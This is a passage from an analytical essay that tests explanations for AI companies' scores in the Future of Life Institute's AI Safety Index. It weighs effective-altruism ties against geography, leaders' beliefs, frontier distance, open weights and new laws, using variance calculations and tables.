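| Top three minus Chinese companies | 1.62 | 1.79 |
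| Meta and xAI minus Chinese companies | −0.12 | 0.63 |

The suspect domains do greatly affect how Meta and xAI compare with the Chinese companies, which score well below them in those domains and slightly above them in the others. The December 2025 edition, which published exact scores for each domain, shows the same pattern. Meta and xAI led the Chinese companies by 0.39 points in the suspect domains and trailed them by 0.19 in the others. The criteria closest to the AI safety community therefore partly hide the resemblance between Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers rather than creating it, mainly because both American companies have published frameworks and the Chinese companies haven't.

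Removing whole domains doesn't remove every criterion of this kind, which weakens the test. Three of the ten information-sharing indicators concern extreme risks, and outsiders can't exclude them because the institute gives only one grade per domain. Those three are unlikely to account for a full-point gap, particularly since Anthropic also leads in governance, where most indicators are about whistleblowing.

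The test also removes only criteria, not graders, since the same panel graded all six domains. Checking the panel requires results from outside the network. F5 Labs, part of a commercial security company, ran its own attacks on models in July 2026. Its scores agreed with the panel's about Anthropic, but about xAI only for Grok 4.3, since the later Grok 4.7 scored far higher.

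## Which explanation fits the scores best?

The EA-presence explanation fits the July 2026 scores better than the geography explanation, mainly because Meta, xAI and Mistral score about as low as the Chinese companies. But the scores fit equally well with the explanation that companies do better when their chief executives take catastrophic risk seriously. Neither EA presence nor country explains why some scores changed so much within a few months. Nine companies are too few to single out one of at least seven possible causes, though their scores can rule out simple explanations.

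### Dividing the nine scores

A common way to compare explanations is by how much of the variance, the spread of the scores around their average, each one accounts for. The nine scores from the Future of Life Institute average 1.27, and the squares of their distances from that average add up to 5.72. Dividing the companies into two groups, replacing each score with its group's average, and repeating the calculation gives a second total. That total divided by 5.72 is the share of the variance that the division accounts for.

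The top three companies average 2.32 and the other six average 0.75. This split accounts for 85% of the variance in the scores (a between-group sum of squares of 4.89). The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the other six average 1.54, a split that accounts for 22% of the variance (a sum of squares of 1.29).

Whether a company belongs to the top three predicts its score far better than whether it is Chinese. The top three also have the strongest EA ties, which supports the EA-presence explanation, but other ways of dividing the same nine companies give reason not to treat this evidence as decisive.

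| Group compared with all the others | Companies in the group | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Top three | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 85% |
| Answered the institute's 2026 survey | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai | 61% |
| American-owned | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 51% |
| At least one documented EA tie | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | 49% |
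| Chinese | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | 22% |

### Why 85% proves little

The top three were chosen by score, and of the 84 ways to pick three companies out of nine, this one explains the largest share of the variation in scores. Even nine evenly spaced scores would give 68% for the top three and 75% for the best possible division into two groups. The 85% is therefore a modest improvement on what scores with no gaps between groups would produce.

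The Chinese group doesn't have this problem, because its members can be identified without looking at the scores. Separating them from the other companies accounts for 22% of the variance in scores, but this is still weak evidence for the geography explanation, since a random division would account for 12.5% on average. Ten of the 84 possible groups of three companies have an average score equal to or lower than the Chinese companies' average.

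The figure also depends heavily on one company. Without Mistral, which joined the index in this edition, the Chinese group would account for 43% of the variance instead of 22%. The top three's share would be 87%, barely changed.

A fair test of EA presence needs a rule that somebody could apply without seeing the scores. One such rule counts every company with at least one documented tie. This adds xAI, because of its adviser Dan Hendrycks, and the share drops to 49%, slightly below the share for American ownership. It returns to 85% only if we decide that xAI's ties are too weak to count. There are good reasons to decide that, but they are more persuasive to someone who already knows that xAI failed.

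Whether a company answered the survey accounts for more of the variance in scores than its nationality does, but that doesn't make answering a questionnaire the main cause of safe AI. Companies with more safety work to describe are probably more willing to answer.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had the three highest scores in December 2024. We can avoid choosing the group after the fact by picking it from that edition and seeing how well it does in the later ones.

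| Edition | Top three | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 69% | 2% |
| July 2025 | 78% | 57% |
| December 2025 | 94% | 39% |
| July 2026 | 85% | 22% |

The group passes this test easily, which means the divide is real and lasting. The Chinese share varies much more. But the later editions cover the same companies, with many of the same policies and reviewers, so they aren't three independent confirmations. We also can't infer the cause of the divide from how long it has lasted, because anything else the top three have had in common since 2024 would account for exactly the same share.

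### Meta, xAI and Mistral

Single companies are more informative here than percentages, because the two explanations disagree about Meta, xAI and Mistral.

If the simple geography explanation were right, Meta and xAI would score near the other American companies, but neither does. Meta fits the explanation better than xAI, since it beat all three Chinese companies, but it scored 0.69 points below Google DeepMind and only 0.44 above Z.ai. xAI scored below two of the Chinese companies. American companies do score higher on average, but that is mostly because of three companies, and country can't explain why those three differ from the other two.

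Mistral's last place is also evidence against the geography explanation, at least the version in which European regulation raises standards. Mistral has no known EA ties, so its low score fits the EA-presence explanation. But its chief executive dismisses catastrophic risk, its models lag behind the best ones, and it has a policy of releasing weights, and any of these would also predict a low score.

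xAI causes trouble for both explanations. It is American, its owner has warned about AI for over a decade, and two of its co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Very little of this concern turned into work that the reviewers could grade. The Future of Life Institute counted no technical safety papers from xAI between 2023 and May 2026.

xAI's legal history is similar. It became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with a duty to have a positive impact on society, and gave up that status in May 2024. A year later, it was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation.

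The EA-presence explanation can still fit xAI's poor score if EA presence means having staff with the authority and time to do safety work, rather than sympathetic owners and advisers. This is a reasonable change, but it makes the explanation less distinctive, because most people would expect a company with such staff to get better safety grades whether or not the staff had any connection to effective altruism.

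### OpenAI after the departures

OpenAI's score rose from 1.32 in December 2024 to 2.28 in July 2026, after many people with EA ties had left. If EA presence drove scores, OpenAI should have done worse. The last directors with clear EA ties lost their seats in 2023, and most of the well-known safety researchers left before the first edition.

About half of the increase in OpenAI's score may have little to do with OpenAI. Anthropic's score rose by 0.53 over the same period and Google DeepMind's by 0.46, so changes in the index or in the industry probably raised all three scores. OpenAI's own changes may explain the rest, which is almost half a point. It had begun answering the survey, published its whistleblowing policy, and become a public benefit corporation.

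OpenAI's research didn't collapse either. The Future of Life Institute's count of technical safety papers is a rough measure of the company's output before and after the departures.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

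xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had none. OpenAI fell well behind Anthropic in 2025, which may reflect the loss of people, including Jan Leike, who moved from one to the other. But it kept publishing far more than any company outside the top three. These counts say nothing about the quality of the papers, and a paper can appear long after its authors did the work.

Defenders of the EA-presence explanation can argue that early staff left behind policies and teams that still work, but that wouldn't explain a rise in OpenAI's score. They can also argue that OpenAI has to keep up with the standard Anthropic sets, because the two compete for the same researchers and business customers. Effective altruism would then have improved OpenAI's score through a rival company rather than through OpenAI's own staff. But xAI and Meta compete with Anthropic too, and it's unclear why the same pressure improved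 their scores so much less.

### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Evidence collection for the last two editions ended on November 8, 2025, and June 3, 2026, less than seven months apart. Between those editions, Meta's score rose 0.22 points and xAI's fell 0.52. Both companies remained American, and there is no public sign that either company's EA ties changed much. Alexandr Wang had already joined Meta in the summer of 2025, before the December edition, so the change of leadership doesn't fit the timing of the rise well either.

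xAI answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in December but not in July, and Meta did the reverse. This probably accounts for part of the change in both companies' scores. Meta's new framework, the reports about Grok's sexual images and the new indicator for safety incidents account for more.

Causes that change slowly could still determine a company's usual level, with scores moving around it from one edition to the next. The top three companies fit this idea, since none of their scores changed by more than 0.07 points between the last two editions. The other companies' scores changed by 0.11 to 0.55 points.

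In July 2026, Meta and xAI together averaged 0.25 points more than the Chinese companies. xAI's score changed by twice that amount from one edition to the next, so it would be unwise to attribute the 0.25 points to country, EA presence or anything else. The 1.33-point gap between the top three companies and Meta and xAI does deserve an explanation, because it is too large and too persistent to dismiss.

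### Leaders' beliefs about catastrophic risk

The strongest alternative to EA presence as an explanation is the beliefs of a company's leaders. Of the nine chief executives, only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Dividing the companies by this signature therefore gives the same top three and accounts for the same 85%. If we count any co-founder's signature, xAI joins the group and the share falls to 49%, the same as for EA ties. Because both explanations group the companies in the same way, we can't tell from the nine scores whether EA presence or leaders' beliefs matter more.

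Disbelief in extreme risks seems to lower a company's score. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Le Monde in 2026 that warnings about such risks were often "distraction tactics". He thinks some large companies use these fears to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller competitors. A company led by someone who believes this has little reason to spend money testing for the risks. Meta was in a similar position under Yann LeCun, and it improved after people with different views took over.

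Leaders' belief that AI is dangerous explains the scores much less well by itself. Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%, while Musk said in 2024 that there was a 10–20% chance of AI going bad. Those estimates are fairly close, but Anthropic scored 2.66 and xAI 0.65. In China, Z.ai's Peng Zhang signed a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, but his company scored only 1.12 that December and 0.88 the following July.

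OpenAI's score rose even as its CEO, Sam Altman, came to sound less worried about AI. He once said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world. By 2025 he expected life during the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive but manageable", and he told Congress that requiring government approval for AI models would be disastrous.

Google DeepMind's example suggests that a company's grade also depends on which leader worries about extreme risks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, often warns about them, but Sundar Pichai, the head of its parent company, Google, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noticed the difference and criticized Google's lobbying, but credited the AI division for its testing and research. A worried chief scientist or division head may raise a company's grade more than a worried owner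 who leaves safety to others.

Beliefs and scores are connected partly because the index gives companies credit when their leaders speak publicly about extreme risks. But that is only one of 37 indicators and can't account for a gap of more than a point. More likely, belief makes a company willing to do safety work, and the company then needs people who know how to do it. Effective altruism can supply both the willingness and the people, which is another reason the two explanations are hard to separate.

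### Distance from the capability frontier

The capability frontier is the level that the best models have reached. A company close to it is more likely to build a model with new dangerous abilities, so it has more reason to test. It also tends to have more money for research. A company several months behind can assume that any danger would already have appeared in someone else's model.

The top three led the field when they wrote their first frameworks, and most of the low scorers have trailed behind. Interconnects puts the usual lag for Chinese models at three to nine months. DeepSeek did not have one of the ten most capable models when the Future of Life Institute chose companies for the July 2026 edition of its index, but the institute kept it in for one more edition because the company was still investing in advanced research.

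xAI is the main problem for this explanation. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* reports that Grok 4.6 scored essentially level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a widely followed intelligence index, and just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The reviewers had graded xAI on an older model, Grok 4.1, so these results don't contradict its July score directly. They do allow a test. If being near the frontier leads companies to take safety more seriously, xAI's grades should now improve without any change in its EA ties.

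Meta doesn't fit especially well either. One of its employees told Axios that the company still felt behind the leading developers, yet its safety score had already risen above every other company's outside the top three. Distance from the frontier probably explains some of the Chinese companies' and Mistral's lack of urgency, but not why xAI did so little as its models got better.

### Open-weight models

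Mistral attributes its result to the index's method. It told Axios that the method penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model and can build in the controls they need. It also argued that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is a risk, and that open models that outsiders can examine are the check on that risk.

Mistral has a point about responsibility, because the index gives credit for filtering requests and watching for misuse, which a company can't do for other people's copies of its model. Mistral's customers might have excellent controls that reviewers never see.

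But anybody who wants to misuse the model can leave those controls out. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that open models are particularly hard to safeguard against misuse. Some of the models the institute tested took up to seven hours to jailbreak, while China Media Project's own attempt took five minutes. A low grade for weak safeguards therefore does not simply reflect prejudice against openness.

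The objection also affects too little of the index to give Mistral a passing grade. It applies best to current harms, where Mistral got an F. Giving Mistral the same C as Google DeepMind in that domain would raise its overall score by about a third of a point, to about 0.66, which is still a failing grade. A company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Meta had a framework while it was releasing open-weight models. Openness can also earn credit. DeepSeek, for example, releases intermediate checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, which outside researchers can use to study how its behaviour develops.

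xAI's low score needs a different explanation, since the index graded it on a proprietary model. For the other low scorers, open weights are difficult to separate from country. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral all release open-weight models, all lack a framework, and all have owners outside the United States. These three facts divide the companies in exactly the same way, so the July scores can't show which one matters. China Media Project calls open-source release effectively a Chinese trademark in AI.

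### Having another main business

Perhaps a company with another main business treats AI as a way to support that business and gives safety less attention. Meta sells advertising, xAI belongs to a rocket company, and Alibaba is mostly known for online shopping. Anthropic and OpenAI depend mainly on their models, so a reputation for unsafe AI would threaten their whole business.

A focus on AI plausibly explains the scores of Anthropic and OpenAI, but not the rest. Google DeepMind belongs to one of the world's largest advertising companies and still scores in the top three, while Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral concentrate on AI and score badly. The five companies that concentrate on AI average 1.32, and the four that belong to larger businesses average 1.21. This division explains less than 1% of the variance in scores. DeepSeek is hard to classify because it grew out of a hedge fund, but moving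 it to the other group only raises the share of variance explained to 9%.

Having another business could also raise a developer's safety score. A large company has lawyers and auditors, has a brand to protect, and can pay for safety research out of other profits. Axios notes that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spent billions from their wider businesses on catching up in AI. Both could have spent more of that money on safety, so a lack of resources is a poor explanation for either company's score.

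### Legal deadlines

New laws explain some of the recent changes much better than EA presence does. The EU's obligations for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California's SB 53 followed in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute links these deadlines to the fuller frameworks that American companies published before the July edition. Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic updated theirs between April 7 and April 29, 2026.

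In places, the companies' documents even use the law's terms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework with nearly the same thresholds, and explains that its own policy reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for much more extreme events. Meta told the institute that it was writing a procedure for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. That phrase comes from SB 53's whistleblower protections.

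The law probably explains part of Meta's improvement. California now requires a framework, so Meta had a reason to have one without any influence from effective altruists.

However, xAI faced the same Californian law, SB 53, left its August 2025 framework unchanged and lost half a point. Signing the European code is a poor predictor of scores, because Meta refused to sign and its score rose, while Mistral signed the whole code and came last. The laws also came too late to create the original divide, since the top three had frameworks before SB 53 existed and already led the index in December 2024.

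Legal deadlines may also encourage companies to publish more while promising less, since SB 53 lets them decide most of what their frameworks contain. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop development when a model reached the highest level of risk. The 2026 version is more detailed, which helped Meta's grade, but it replaces that promise with a weaker one, to "develop with mitigations."

If American companies now publish frameworks because American states require them, then location does affect scores through the law, even though it doesn't explain the original gap between Anthropic and Meta.

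### How location and EA presence overlap

These companies don't allow a clean test of EA presence against location, as their average July 2026 scores show. So far this comparison has treated the two as competing explanations.

| | Substantial EA ties, now or in the past | Weak EA ties or none known |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Europe | 2.32 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | 0.77 (Meta, xAI, Mistral) |
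| China | No company | 0.74 (Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud) |

The right-hand column is the best evidence in the scores that EA presence matters more than country. Among companies with weak ties, the Western ones scored only 0.03 points higher than the Chinese ones. Without Mistral, the gap is 0.25 points, which is still much smaller than the gap of about 1.5 points in the top row.

No Chinese company in the index has substantial EA ties, so nobody can tell whether such ties would raise a Chinese company's score by as much as elsewhere. The effect might be smaller in China, because Chinese law directs companies to report to regulators and the index rewards public disclosure. It might also be larger, because so few people in China already work on AI safety.

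The cell is empty because EA networks cluster around San Francisco, Oxford and London. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind started in London. Their founders could meet people from these networks at conferences, hire them, and raise money from the same donors. *how good would a ccp dominated ai future be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the movement as far more prominent in the West than in China, though still very niche. Somebody starting an AI company in Hangzhou would have had to look much harder for the same people, and Chinese rules on foreign nonprofits would have made it harder to get funding from these networks.

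EA presence may therefore be one of the ways location affects safety. If so, EA and geography would both be causes, because a developer's location would affect how much EA presence it has, and that presence would affect its safety.

The 0.03-point gap compares only companies with weak EA ties, so it excludes any effect location has by making strong ties more likely. It reflects only the effect of location through other routes, such as laws and political culture. The small gap suggests that those routes made little difference to overall scores in July 2026, but it doesn't suggest that Anthropic could have started anywhere.

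Location alone doesn't explain the scores. Meta and xAI both developed within an hour's drive of San Francisco, and Mistral is based in Paris, a short train ride from London. All three could have recruited from EA networks but mostly didn't. A nearby company has the opportunity to hire such people, but its founders and managers still have to want them and listen to them.

Some of the other ways location affects the scores may become more important. The reluctance to debate long-term risks that Interconnects found among Chinese researchers comes partly from location's effect on their beliefs, but local conditions can change. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), China has begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely, and in February 2025 it launched its own counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. If Chinese scores rise as that work develops, while EA ties there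 remain rare, it would show that a country can produce safer companies by a route other than EA ties.

An equally useful opposite case would be a company far from San Francisco, Oxford and London that hired heavily from EA networks. Its scores would show how much hiring from those networks matters outside the places where they formed. G42 in Abu Dhabi comes closest, since it scored higher than Meta and Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings after SaferAI helped write G42's framework. But a framework is only one document, and the AI Safety Index has never graded G42.
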